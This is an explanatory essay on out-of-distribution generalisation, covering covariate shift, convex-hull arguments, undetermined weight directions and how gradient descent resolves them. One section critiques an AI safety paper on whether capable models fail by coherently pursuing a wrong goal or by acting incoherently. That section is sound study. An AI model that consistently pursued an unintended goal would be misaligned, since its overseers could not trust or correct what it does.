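# Input dimensionality, simple rules and the predictability of out-of-distribution generalisation

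## What does it mean to generalise out of distribution, and to do so predictably?

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes those parameters until the function reproduces a set of examples, such as photographs with their labels, or the position of a pendulum now and a moment later. Generalisation means giving good answers on inputs outside that set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the harder case in which the new inputs come from a different source than the examples did. This happens when a hospital buys a scanner from another manufacturer, or when forecasters run a weather model trained on data from the last forty years in a climate that has since warmed.

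A set of examples constrains a function only near those examples. Farther away, functions that fit the examples equally well can give different outputs, and something other than the data determines which function the user gets. Two common ideas are that this problem grows with the number of input variables and that it is less severe for simple rules. Both use words with several meanings, especially "dimension" and "predictable", so those words need to be defined first.

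### Training and test distributions

The usual theory of learning assumes that each example, a pair of an input x and a correct output y, is drawn at random from a training distribution. As long as later examples come from the same distribution, the model's future error can be estimated by testing it on held-out examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, lists the usual ways this assumption fails. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the correct output for any given input stays the same. Under label shift, the mix of outputs changes (more dogs, fewer cats), but each class looks the same as before. Under concept shift, the relationship between input and output changes.

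Covariate shift is the natural setting for asking what a model does with unfamiliar inputs, because those inputs still have right answers, determined the same way as in training. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) defines it formally. Training inputs follow P_train(x), test inputs follow a different distribution P_OOD(x), and the labels for both follow the same conditional distribution P(y | x).

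Whether a change counts as covariate shift depends on the model's inputs. If a factory changes its furnace temperature and the temperature is one of those inputs, the change is covariate shift. If it isn't, the change is concept shift, because the same inputs now lead to different outputs, and the inputs alone no longer determine the output.

### The red pixel

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a simple example. A neural network learns to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs. The top-left pixel of every training image happens to be red. The network does extremely well, and then someone shows it an image whose top-left pixel is yellow.

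The intended rule, which outputs the animal, fits the training data. So does "animal XOR pixel colour" (XOR means "exclusive or"), which outputs the animal if the pixel is red and the other animal if it is yellow.

| Image | In the training data? | "Animal" rule | "Animal XOR pixel colour" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | yes | cat | cat |
| Dog, red pixel | yes | dog | dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | no | cat | dog |
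| Dog, yellow pixel | no | dog | cat |

The rules give the same label to every training image and different labels to every image with a yellow pixel. More training images would not distinguish them, and neither would a held-out test set, because the pixel is red in all of those images too. Both are consistent rules, meaning rules in the model's class that fit all the training data. If rules can depend only on the animal and the pixel's colour, there are two other consistent rules, one that labels every image with a yellow pixel "cat" and one that labels every such image "dog". The pixel is a frozen input, one that stays constant throughout training and may change afterwards. Its colour is the simplest case of an undetermined direction, a direction along which consistent rules may differ.

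Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody seriously expects a real network to start calling cats dogs because of one pixel. They argue that the classical theorems about learning cannot explain why it doesn't, because those theorems assume that the training and test distributions are the same, and here they differ. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the more general point that training minimises error on in-distribution data, so by definition the objective does not specify performance on other data.

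The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this puzzle in 1946, when he asked why green emeralds count as evidence that emeralds are green and not that they are "grue", that is, green until some future date and blue afterwards. He argued that which word seems simpler depends on which words one starts with. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words would find "green" more complicated, since they would have to define it with a date. Similarly, one can write down a class of models for the classifier in which the XOR rule is short and the plain animal rule is long. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that even when the sample, the class of rules and both distributions are fixed, success OOD still depends on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it choose one rule over another when both fit the sample.

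### A new sample is not the same as a new region

Loosely speaking, a model interpolates on familiar inputs and extrapolates on unfamiliar ones. The usual definition is based on the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A model interpolates when it makes a prediction for an input inside the hull, and extrapolates when the input is outside it.

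With many inputs, the definition no longer separates interpolation from extrapolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that above about 100 dimensions a new sample from the *same* distribution almost never lands in the hull. They cite a theorem for points spread uniformly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance of landing inside the hull goes to one if the number of training points exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if it is smaller. The theorem describes the limit, but as a rough guide to scale, the formula gives about 11 trillion points at d = 100.

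Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected a few of the 512 numbers that a trained image network uses to represent each ImageNet photograph. The hull of a million training photographs contained 90% of test photographs when they kept 10 numbers, but only 1% when they kept 30. Image networks classify photographs outside the hull well, so being outside it doesn't indicate that an input is OOD. An input inside the hull can also be OOD. If the training inputs form two separate clusters, the gap between them lies inside the hull but contains no training inputs.

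A better dividing line is whether the training distribution gives the region any probability. *Contextures* (2025) uses it to split covariate shift into two kinds. In subpopulation shift, the test distribution reweights kinds of input that training already covered, whereas in domain generalisation it may include inputs that training could never have produced. Aaronson and colleagues measure this with the weight ratio, which is the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability among all events with a test probability of at least ε. If dogs make up 10% of training images and 50% of test images, and nothing else changes, the ratio is 0.2, and the classical guarantee still holds with roughly five times as many examples. If the top-left pixel is yellow in at least a fraction ε of test images but never in training, the ratio is zero, and no number of examples is enough.

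*Contextures* studies only subpopulation shift, on the grounds that the training sets of large general-purpose models are so big that truly novel test inputs are very unlikely. That may be fair for web text, but it fits poorly for a laboratory that ran every experiment at one pressure, since any other pressure would be a novel input.

### Three kinds of dimension

"High-dimensional" can refer to at least three different counts, which can differ widely. Suppose a model receives one reading from each of a building's 1,000 temperature sensors. Its input dimension, the number of separate numbers it receives, is 1,000. Suppose also that 20 heaters drive all the temperatures, and each reading is a fixed weighted sum of the heaters' outputs. The readings then vary in only 20 independent directions, however long anyone records them, so the intrinsic dimension of the training inputs is 20. If the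 model has to raise an alarm when the average of the three sensors in the server room passes 30 degrees, the true rule depends on three inputs, so the relevant dimension is 3.

A model can fail out of distribution because these counts differ. The same heaters warm the whole building, so a model could work out the server-room temperature from 20 suitably placed corridor sensors and fit the training data perfectly without using the three sensors that matter. If someone then opens a corridor window, the readings move outside the 20 directions in which they had always varied, into the other 980, and the rule based on corridor sensors no longer gives the same answer as the rule based on the three server-room sensors.

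The middle count needs care when data are curved. One number is enough to locate a bead on a bent wire, but the bead moves in all three directions of the room, so counting independent directions, as in the building, gives three. Balestriero and colleagues call the one-number count the intrinsic dimension and the count of three the dimension of the convex hull, and they find that only the hull's dimension determines whether new samples fall inside it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) says that data of high *intrinsic* dimension force a model to extrapolate even without any shift, which is right for flat data but understates the problem for curved data.

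Relevant dimension depends on the choice of coordinates. A rule that uses the sum of all 1,000 readings depends on every input but on only one direction. Aaronson and colleagues therefore treat both sparse rules, which depend on only a few of the available inputs, and "subspace juntas", which depend on the inputs only through a few weighted sums, whichever inputs those sums involve. In the red-pixel story, the plain animal rule is sparse if "animal" counts as one input, but not if the inputs are the actual pixels.

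### Three senses of "predictable"

When somebody calls a model's OOD behaviour predictable, they may mean any of the following.

- **Agreement between runs.** Train the model again with a different random seed (the number that sets its starting parameters and the order of its examples) and it gives the same outputs.
- **Forecastability.** An observer can say what the model will output before seeing it do so.
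- **Correctness.** The output is right.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses the standard measures of correctness and agreement. A model's accuracy is the probability that its output equals the true label, and the agreement of two models is the probability that their outputs equal each other. Agreement is an attractive stand-in for accuracy because measuring it requires no labels.

A network can generalise predictably without generalising correctly. Suppose every training run of the cat-and-dog network learns the same one of the rules that fit the training data, "cat whenever the pixel is yellow". Every run then answers "cat" on yellow-pixel images, so an observer who knows the rule can predict these outputs without looking at the pictures. But on a test set of such images, the network is right only half the time if cats and dogs are balanced, and never if all the images are dogs.

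Kang and colleagues found that networks with high-dimensional inputs often drift towards one fixed output as the inputs become less like the training data. This output is close to the best guess one could make from the training labels without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, that guess is "50% cat", which reasonably reflects the uncertainty. A network that predicts river levels, however, might predict the average level during a flood. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that such a fallback is in some respects more dangerous than an absurd prediction, because a plausible, middling number doesn't arouse suspicion.

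Models can also agree on wrong answers without any constant. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained one standard image network 50 times, changing only the seed, and tested it on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. Two runs gave different answers on 51% of the images, against about 25% on ordinary test images of the same classes. They agreed on the other 49%, but the average run was right on only 26%, so two runs made the same mistake on at least 23% of the images. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports something similar for separately built language models on ordinary benchmark questions. When two models are both wrong, they pick the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance, and this tendency is stronger in more accurate models.

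The implication does run the other way. If two runs are each right on 95% of inputs, they must agree on at least 90%.

Forecastability is the hardest of the three to define, because it depends on what the observer may look at. If training runs agree, the observer can always use the crude method of training a spare copy and seeing how it answers the input. If runs disagree, the spare copy is useless, but inspecting the trained model itself may still help. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to classify strings of brackets. The rules "as many opening as closing brackets" and "properly nested" fitted the training strings equally well. On strings where the two rules give different answers, changing only the random seed could move a model's score by more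 than 90 percentage points.

Yet Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a model would follow on the new strings by checking, on strings like those in training, whether any of its attention heads (components that weigh up positions in the input) picked out the brackets that break the nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. About a third of the models that mostly followed the rule had no such head. Different runs therefore agreed poorly, but each model's behaviour was fairly predictable, though only to an observer who could inspect its internals, and in a toy task where the candidate rules were known beforehand.

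*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses "predictable" in another sense, to mean that one can forecast whether a system will *succeed*, which need not involve forecasting what it will output. It gives the example of six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding and another as fog thickens, and a passenger can plan around either. Two others fail in no pattern that a simple formula would catch. Success can be much easier to forecast than output. For the image networks of D'Amour and colleagues, accuracy on ObjectNet varied between runs by a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points, so one could forecast the next run's score almost exactly. But using another run's answer to guess its answer to a given photograph would work only about half the time.

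### The two claims

The dimensionality claim is that when a model receives more numbers as input, its training data leave its behaviour undetermined along more directions in input space, so it is harder to predict what the model will do on OOD inputs.

The simplicity claim is that a model that learns a simple rule, such as one that depends on few input variables, maintains its performance on OOD inputs more reliably than a model that learns a complicated rule.

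As worded, the dimensionality claim is about agreement and whether answers can be forecast, while the simplicity claim is mostly about whether they are correct. A network that answers "cat" to every yellow-pixel image would be evidence against the first claim but wouldn't support the second, even though its rule for those images is very simple. The two claims also depend on different numbers. In the building example, the number that matters for the dimensionality claim is the 980 undetermined directions (the input dimension minus the intrinsic dimension), while for the simplicity claim it is the 3 inputs that the alarm rule depends on. Aaronson and colleagues have proved a version of the simplicity claim for sparse rules, under a condition that limits how far the inputs in use may shift.

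## Why do more input dimensions leave more of the learned rule undetermined?

The building with 1,000 temperature sensors and 20 heaters had 980 directions in which its readings never moved. The effect of such directions on a learned rule is easiest to see when the rule is a weighted sum of the inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Suppose two of the sensors hang side by side and have always shown the same temperature, and the correct output is that temperature. The rules x₁, x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/2 and 3x₁ − 2x₂ all fit every reading. If a draught then cools only the first sensor by 5 degrees, the outputs of the four rules fall by 5, 0, 2.5 and 15 degrees, respectively.

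In general, each training example gives one equation that the d weights must satisfy. If the training inputs lie in only r directions, every input is a combination of r fixed vectors, so after r independent examples, further equations only repeat what the first r already imply. If weights w fit the examples, we can add any vector v at right angles to all r fixed vectors. Then v·x = 0 for every training input x, so w + v fits equally well. The possible choices of v fill a space of d − r dimensions, so d − r independent combinations of the weights are undetermined. In the building example, 980 combinations stay undetermined however long someone records the sensors.

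The number of free weights is d − r. A new sensor that responds only to the same 20 heaters raises d but not r, so it adds a free weight. If it instead varies independently of all the other sensors, it raises both d and r, and adds no free weight as long as there are enough samples.

### Rules with more freedom than a weighted sum

A quadratic rule also contains squares and products of pairs of inputs. With d inputs, it has one constant, d linear terms and d(d + 1)/2 second-degree terms, for a total of (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients. That is 10 for 3 inputs and 5,151 for 100. Data that vary in only r directions can determine (r + 1)(r + 2)/2 of them, because on such data a quadratic rule in d inputs is equivalent to a quadratic rule in r inputs.

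The table gives the counts for 100 inputs, with a constant term in every rule. The last column is for data in which 99 inputs vary freely and one stays fixed.

| Rule | Coefficients | Free if data vary in 20 directions | Free if one input is frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 101 | 80 | 1 |
| Quadratic | 5,151 | 4,920 | 101 |
| Cubic | 176,851 | 175,080 | 5,151 |

Freezing one input leaves 101 of the quadratic rule's coefficients undetermined, because that input may have a linear effect, a squared effect, and an interaction with each of the other 99 inputs. A laboratory that ran every experiment at one pressure doesn't know what pressure does or whether its findings about temperature hold at other pressures.

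If every input is either 0 or 1, we can count all possible rules without assuming anything about their form. Suppose the correct output equals one relevant input, and s other inputs stay at 0 throughout training. There are 2^(s+1) possible combinations of input values, and training covers two of them. A rule can give either answer on each of the remaining 2(2^s − 1) combinations, so 2^(2(2^s − 1)) rules are consistent with the training data.

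For s = 1 this gives 4 rules, the same ones as in the red-pixel story. It gives 64 for s = 2, 16,384 for s = 3, and a number with 616 digits for s = 10.

The counts are this large because every rule is allowed. If the class contains only XORs of some of the inputs, 8 rules are consistent for s = 3 instead of 16,384. A larger count also doesn't mean that rules disagree more often. On any unseen input, exactly half of the unrestricted consistent rules output 1 and half output 0, so two picked at random disagree with probability one half, whether s is 1 or 10.

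### Frozen and undersampled directions

Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of 100 inputs that all vary independently, and it is trained on 60 examples. The examples leave 40 directions in the space of weights undetermined. These directions are undersampled, and 40 more examples from the same source will determine them if the outputs contain no noise. Now suppose that 40 of the inputs are zero in every example, while the other 60 still vary independently. There are again 40 undetermined directions after 60 examples, but these remain undetermined even after 60 million. They are frozen, and only data from a different source can help.

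A theorem by Aaronson and colleagues has a separate place for each problem. It concerns rules that answer yes or no, and it gives a number of training examples m after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent rule is right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of test inputs:

m ≥ (C·V / ερ) · log(1 / δερ)

C is a constant, and ρ is the weight ratio, which measures how well training covers the events that matter at test time. V is the VC-dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with d inputs, V is d + 1, so doubling the inputs roughly doubles the data needed. For unrestricted rules on s + 1 binary inputs, V is 2^(s+1). Adding inputs raises V, but a large enough sample can always make up for that. Frozen inputs affect ρ instead. In cases like the yellow pixel, ρ is zero and the theorem no longer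 applies. Aaronson and colleagues note that the theorem therefore excludes most of the OOD cases people care about in practice.

Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, makes a similar distinction geometrically. The convex hull consists of weighted averages of the data points. Allowing negative weights, with the total still equal to one, gives the affine hull, which is the whole flat space through the data. For two points, the convex hull is the line segment between them and the affine hull is the entire line through them. Ord uses "extrapolation" only for prediction outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, and "hyperpolation" for prediction outside both.

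Ord's distinction matches the one between undersampled and frozen directions only when the sample is large. Sixty points span at most 59 dimensions, so with 100 freely varying inputs, almost every new point lies outside their affine hull even though the distribution hasn't shifted. Finding the frozen directions would require the affine hull of everything the source can produce, which a small sample doesn't reveal.

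Data on a slice can provide evidence about what happens off it, but cannot determine it. One of Ord's examples is the curve cos(√(x² + 400)), observed along a line where a second input y is fixed at −20. One rule that fits the data ignores y and uses the same curve everywhere. Another is cos(√(x² + y²)), a pattern of circular ripples, which fits equally well because y² is 400 along that line. At x = 0 and y = 0, the ripple rule gives 1 and the rule that ignores y gives about 0.41. Ord conjectures that the ripple rule is the best extension of the curve. Its formula is simpler, even though it uses more inputs, because it doesn't need an unexplained 400.

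An input can fall anywhere between frozen and well sampled. When outputs are noisy, the uncertainty in a fitted weight is proportional to the noise and inversely proportional to both the spread of the data in the corresponding direction and the square root of the number of samples. An input that varied one hundredth as much as the others therefore needs 10,000 times as many samples for its weight to be estimated as precisely. In practice, a furnace temperature that varied by half a degree is nearly equivalent to a frozen one.

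Ord asks whether a few new examples just off the existing subspace would help much. They help a great deal for a weighted sum with exact outputs, where one example per frozen direction is enough to determine the rule. The quadratic rule with one frozen input out of 100 needs 101 new examples, including some at a third value of that input. For an unrestricted binary rule, each new example determines the output for only one unseen combination of inputs.

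### How far apart are the consistent rules after a shift?

Even a thousand free weights don't matter if the consistent rules still give nearly the same output. For weighted sums, the outputs of two consistent rules differ by exactly |u·δ|, where u is the difference between the rules in the k = d − r free weights and δ is the part of the shift that falls in the k undetermined directions. How much the rules disagree as k grows therefore depends on how large u and δ are.

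We can make either of two assumptions about u. In the first, every free weight differs by 1 between the two rules, with a random sign, however many weights there are. In the second, u as a whole has length 1, so each of the k free weights differs by only 1/√k. With one free weight, the two assumptions are the same, and a shift of 1 gives a disagreement of 1. The table shows results for 100 free weights, using typical (root-mean-square) values where something is random.

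| Shift in the undetermined directions | Each weight differs by 1 | Whole difference has length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate moves by 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Random direction, total length 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Worst direction, total length 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Every coordinate moves by 1, random signs | 10 | 1 |
| Every coordinate moves by 1, worst signs | 100 | 10 |

So disagreement can grow in proportion to k, grow with its square root, stay the same or shrink. The argument that high dimensions cause trouble is strongest when a shift changes many inputs at once, or when an adversary chooses the shift. Opening all the windows in the building changes hundreds of sensor readings, so the length of the shift grows with the number of sensors. If one sensor breaks, only its own reading changes, and adding more sensors doesn't make that shift worse.

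The column that applies depends on how the weights are chosen. If each weight keeps its size as inputs are added, outputs grow even on ordinary data. Designers therefore commonly start a network's weights at a size proportional to 1/√d, which corresponds to the right-hand column. In a linear model, gradient descent (the standard training method) then leaves the free weights at their starting values, so two runs differ only by their random starts.

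In the binary case, predictability also depends on the chance of meeting an unfamiliar input. If each of s frozen inputs independently changes with probability 1% after training, a new case contains at least one change with probability 1 − 0.99^s. This is 1% for one frozen input and 63% for a hundred. Two random unrestricted rules disagree on half of the cases with a change, so their overall disagreement rises from 0.5% to about 32%. More frozen inputs make behaviour harder to predict here because each is another input that can change. If exactly one of them changed every time, the disagreement rate would be 50% for any s.

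When new inputs add no new variation to the training data, counting dimensions is enough to show that the number of undetermined directions grows. The claim that outputs also become harder to predict requires an extra assumption about the distribution shift and the sizes of the free weights.

### How many samples does it take to surround a new one?

Another argument based on dimension uses the convex hull of the training data and involves no distribution shift. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that new samples almost never fall inside this hull. The threshold they give needs a correction, which strengthens their conclusion.

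A point lies outside the convex hull of the training points exactly when some hyperplane through it leaves all of them on one side. If the data are Gaussian, with d independent inputs that each have standard deviation 1, almost every sample lies about √d from the centre. Consider the hyperplane through a new sample that is perpendicular to the line joining the sample to the centre. A training point falls beyond this hyperplane only if its coordinate along that line exceeds about √d, which has probability roughly e^(−d/2). Until there are about e^(d/2) training points, there are probably none beyond the hyperplane, and the new sample is therefore outside the hull.

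Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and Pafis (2022) prove in *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes* that this estimate is sharp. For any small ε, as d grows, the chance of landing inside goes to zero if the number of points stays below e^((1/2 − ε)d), and to one if it stays above e^((1/2 + ε)d). At d = 100, e^(d/2) is about 5 × 10²¹. Points spread uniformly through a ball require an even larger number, around d^((d+1)/2), or very roughly 10¹⁰⁰ at d = 100. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* also points out. In 100 dimensions, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outer 5% of the radius.

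Balestriero and colleagues give a threshold for the ball of about 11 trillion points at d = 100, which is far too low. The 1988 theorem they cite for it is about a different event, that every point in a sample is a corner of the sample's own hull. This stops being true at around 2^(d/2) points, when the first few points fall inside the hull of the others. For a *new* point to fall inside with high probability, the hull has to fill most of the ball, and that takes vastly more data.

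The Gaussian formula, e^(d/2), reaches a million points at about d = 28, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. Balestriero and colleagues' ImageNet test, which also used a million photographs, roughly matches this. When a network described each photograph with 20 numbers, 26% of the test photographs were inside the hull, and with 30 numbers almost none were, so the share fell at slightly fewer dimensions than the formula suggests. When random weighted sums of the pixels replaced the network's numbers, 22% were still inside at 30.

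They repeated the test on raw pixels from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. In one version they kept a patch from the centre of each image and gradually enlarged it. In another they blurred the whole image and shrank it to a few pixels. In both versions, the share of test images inside the hull fell roughly exponentially with the number of pixel values and became negligible long before the images reached full size.

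Two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional data hide whether a point lies inside the convex hull of the others. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight popular dimensionality-reduction methods to the 256 corners of an eight-dimensional cube. No corner lies in the convex hull of the rest, but many appeared in the plots to be surrounded by others.

The hull result describes very severe undersampling, not the effect of frozen directions. New samples from the same source vary only in the directions in which the training data varied, so adding frozen inputs doesn't change how many samples it takes to surround a new one.

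### Does being outside the hull cause errors?

The data can determine the output for a new input even when that input lies outside the convex hull of the training inputs. For example, 100 linearly independent, noise-free examples fix all the weights of a linear rule with 100 inputs. If the true rule is linear, the learned rule is then correct everywhere, although practically every new input lies outside the hull. If the rule can be any function, the data determine its output only at the training inputs, so a new input in the middle of the hull is as undetermined as one far away. Whether the data determine an output therefore depends on the class of rules allowed, while the hull depends only on the training inputs.

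Balestriero and colleagues also reject hull membership as an indicator of performance. Their critics mostly accept the geometry but object to the word "extrapolation", or to the space in which hull membership is tested.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, makes the second objection. For example, one unit in a network might respond most strongly to objects on the left and another to objects on the right. As an object moves from left to right, the pair of responses traces a curve. A position midway between two training positions is an obvious interpolation, but the responses to it fall outside the straight segment that joins the responses to those two positions.

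To undo this kind of bending, Bonnasse-Gahot first trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. He then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, on the 128 units of the classifiers' last hidden layer. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and the better classifiers needed fewer. In that small space, most test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

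This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the convex hull of tens of thousands of points in four dimensions contains almost any point similar to them. Bonnasse-Gahot doesn't rely on it either. At a given number of dimensions, the share of test images inside the hull had no obvious relation to accuracy. However, the nearer a test image was to the training set, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly, and this pattern was stronger in better networks.

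The same thing happens with quite different data. In *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021) studied models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them from a numerical description of each atom's surroundings. They compressed these descriptions into the directions in which the data varied most. Every test case lay inside the training hull when they kept two directions, but almost none did when they kept 10 to 20, which is about how many the models needed to reach their best accuracy.

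The separation appeared when the training data came from liquid water and the test data from 54 forms of ice, which is a real shift. It also appeared for a cluster of 13 gold atoms that vibrated without rearranging. For four of the six materials in another dataset, a noticeable share of test cases fell inside the hull, but these were exact copies of surroundings in the training set.

Zeni and colleagues conclude that hull membership gives no information about the accuracy of such models. They propose measuring the density of training data around a test point, using the distance to its nearest neighbours. Average force errors were larger where this density was lower, though the relationship depended on the material and the choice of description. A later review, *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), notes that in many dimensions a hull test marks most points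 as out-of-distribution, so it no longer identifies the risky ones. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) had made this point for the extreme case where input dimensions outnumber samples and a new point almost never falls inside the hull. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) instead measures how far outside the hull a test image lies.

Distance and density are better guides than the convex hull, but they treat every input dimension alike. A photograph with one yellow pixel is extremely close to the training photographs by any ordinary measure, yet the plain animal rule and the XOR rule disagree on it. Nearness to the data makes an answer safer only if the model's output can't change much over a short distance in a direction in which the training data never varied.

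### An exponential claim about optimisers

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI safety, contains a stronger version of the dimensionality argument. It examines whether capable AI models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from each of several language models and measured what share of the error came from variation between the answers. That share was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer.

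In a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hägele and colleagues offer a reason to expect this. A language model producing text is a dynamical system, meaning that its current state determines how it changes next, or in this case the probabilities of each change. An optimiser is a dynamical system that keeps moving towards a goal. They write that the number of constraints needed for steady progress often "grows exponentially with the dimensionality of the state space".

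The post asserts this without a derivation or a citation. The paper makes a different claim, that systems which optimise a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, meaning that one picked at random has probability zero of being an optimiser. This doesn't imply any growth with dimension, because a single point has measure zero even on a one-dimensional line. The paper adds that the difficulty gets worse as larger models acquire larger state spaces, but states that it doesn't explore the mechanisms experimentally or theoretically.

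Whether the exponential claim is true depends on the class of systems, just as the number of consistent rules depended on the class of rules. For example, suppose a system has d coordinates, each changing at a rate m_i·x_i, and the goal is to bring them all to zero. The sum of their squares falls steadily from every starting point if and only if every m_i is negative, so the number of constraints grows linearly with d. The share of systems that meet all the constraints, however, shrinks exponentially. If the signs are random, the share is 2^(−d), which is 1 in 16 for d = 4 and about 10⁻³⁰ for d = 100.

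The number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d, when the system's behaviour in each part of its state space can be unrelated to its behaviour elsewhere. With 10 intervals per axis, the motion has to point the right way in each of 10^d cells, or 10,000 for d = 4. Trained networks are somewhere between these extremes, since what they learn in one region affects what they do in others. The post's use of "often" may be meant to allow for this, but neither the post nor the paper states where real models fall.

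The post presents one experiment as a direct test of the difficulty, but that experiment varied only the size of the model, not the dimension of the state space. Hägele and colleagues trained Transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate an optimiser step by step as it descended a bowl-shaped loss function, which had four inputs in every run. They then let each model run for 2,048 steps on its own output. As the models got larger, the consistent part of their error shrank faster than the inconsistent part, so the remaining error became more erratic. This result cannot show that the number of constraints grows with dimension, exponentially or otherwise.

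## What do trained networks do where the data left them free?

If training inputs vary in only r of d directions, they leave d − r combinations of a linear rule's weights undetermined. A trained model still has a definite value for every weight, so the training procedure determines those combinations.

### Gradient descent leaves free weights where they started

Gradient descent begins with some initial weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. For a linear rule f(x) = w·x and examples (x_i, y_i), the usual measure of error is

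L(w) = ½ Σ (w·x_i − y_i)²

and a step of size η changes the weights by

Δw = −η Σ (w·x_i − y_i) x_i

Each bracket is a single number, so the step is a weighted sum of the training inputs and lies in their span (the set of all such sums). We can split w into a part inside the span and a part at right angles to it. Training fits the first part to the data and never changes the second.

In the training data, the two sensors that hang side by side always show the same temperature, so every input has two equal entries. Each training step therefore adds the same amount to both weights, and w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value. Fitting the data also requires w₁ + w₂ = 1. Together, these two conditions determine which rule the model learns, and therefore what it predicts when a draught cools only the first sensor by 5 degrees.

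| Starting weights | Trained rule | Change in output after the draught |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | −2.5 degrees |
| (0.7, −0.3) | x₁ | −5 degrees |
| (2.5, −2.5) | 3x₁ − 2x₂ | −15 degrees |

Starting at zero gives the consistent rule with the smallest sum of squared weights. Weight decay gets close to the same rule from any start. It adds ½λ|w|² to the error, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. Fitting the data counteracts this shrinkage in the determined part of w but not in the free part, which after T steps has been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^T. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the free part takes about 6,900 steps to halve, so a short training run may leave most of its random starting value in place.

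Both methods make linear models agree across runs, but they don't ensure that the models are right. Each amounts to a guess about the free directions that depends on how the inputs were prepared. Suppose a laboratory ran every experiment at one pressure p, and its model contains a constant b and a pressure weight w. Leaving the other inputs aside, the data fix only the total b + wp, which we can call c. If the units make p equal to 1, training both from zero gives b = w = c/2, so the model predicts that doubling the pressure adds c/2 to the output. If the units make p equal to 10, wp makes up nearly all of c, and the predicted effect of doubling is 0.99c. If the laboratory first subtracts the average from each input, as is common, the pressure input is zero in every experiment and the model predicts that doubling the pressure has no effect.

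Few real inputs are completely constant, but some vary very little. Gradient descent corrects a weight at a speed proportional to the variance of its input, so if an input's standard deviation is one hundredth of the others', its weight trains 10,000 times more slowly. That weight may still be close to its starting value when training stops, even though the data would have determined it with longer training.

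### Hidden units keep their starting weights too

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A two-layer ReLU network combines m of these units:

N(x) = Σ u_i · max(w_i·x, 0)

Each training example changes w_i by some multiple of that example's input, so the argument for linear rules applies to every hidden unit. But the remedy of starting all the hidden weights at exactly zero no longer works, because the network wouldn't learn. Designers start them at random instead.

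Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, work out the consequences for a network that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of N(x). Their training data lie in a flat subspace with ℓ fewer dimensions than the input, and they train only the hidden weights, which start with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Consider a point in the subspace at which k of the m units are active. With high probability, the output's rate of change at right angles to the subspace is at least

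√(kℓ / 2md)

If half the units are active and half the directions are frozen, this is 0.35 for any d. An image with 10,000 pixel values of about 1 has a length of 100, while the network's outputs for the hardest training points grow only very slowly with d. A change much shorter than the image may therefore flip the answer.

A steep slope at one point doesn't prove that such a change exists, because the slope may not continue. Melamed and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which shows that a short move along a single direction at right angles to the data flips the label of any point in the subspace (forwards for one class, backwards for the other). The theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). For 100 hidden units and 100,000 inputs that is about 66,000 frozen directions, so the theorem covers only narrow networks with very many frozen directions. They regard this condition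 as a limitation of their proof technique.

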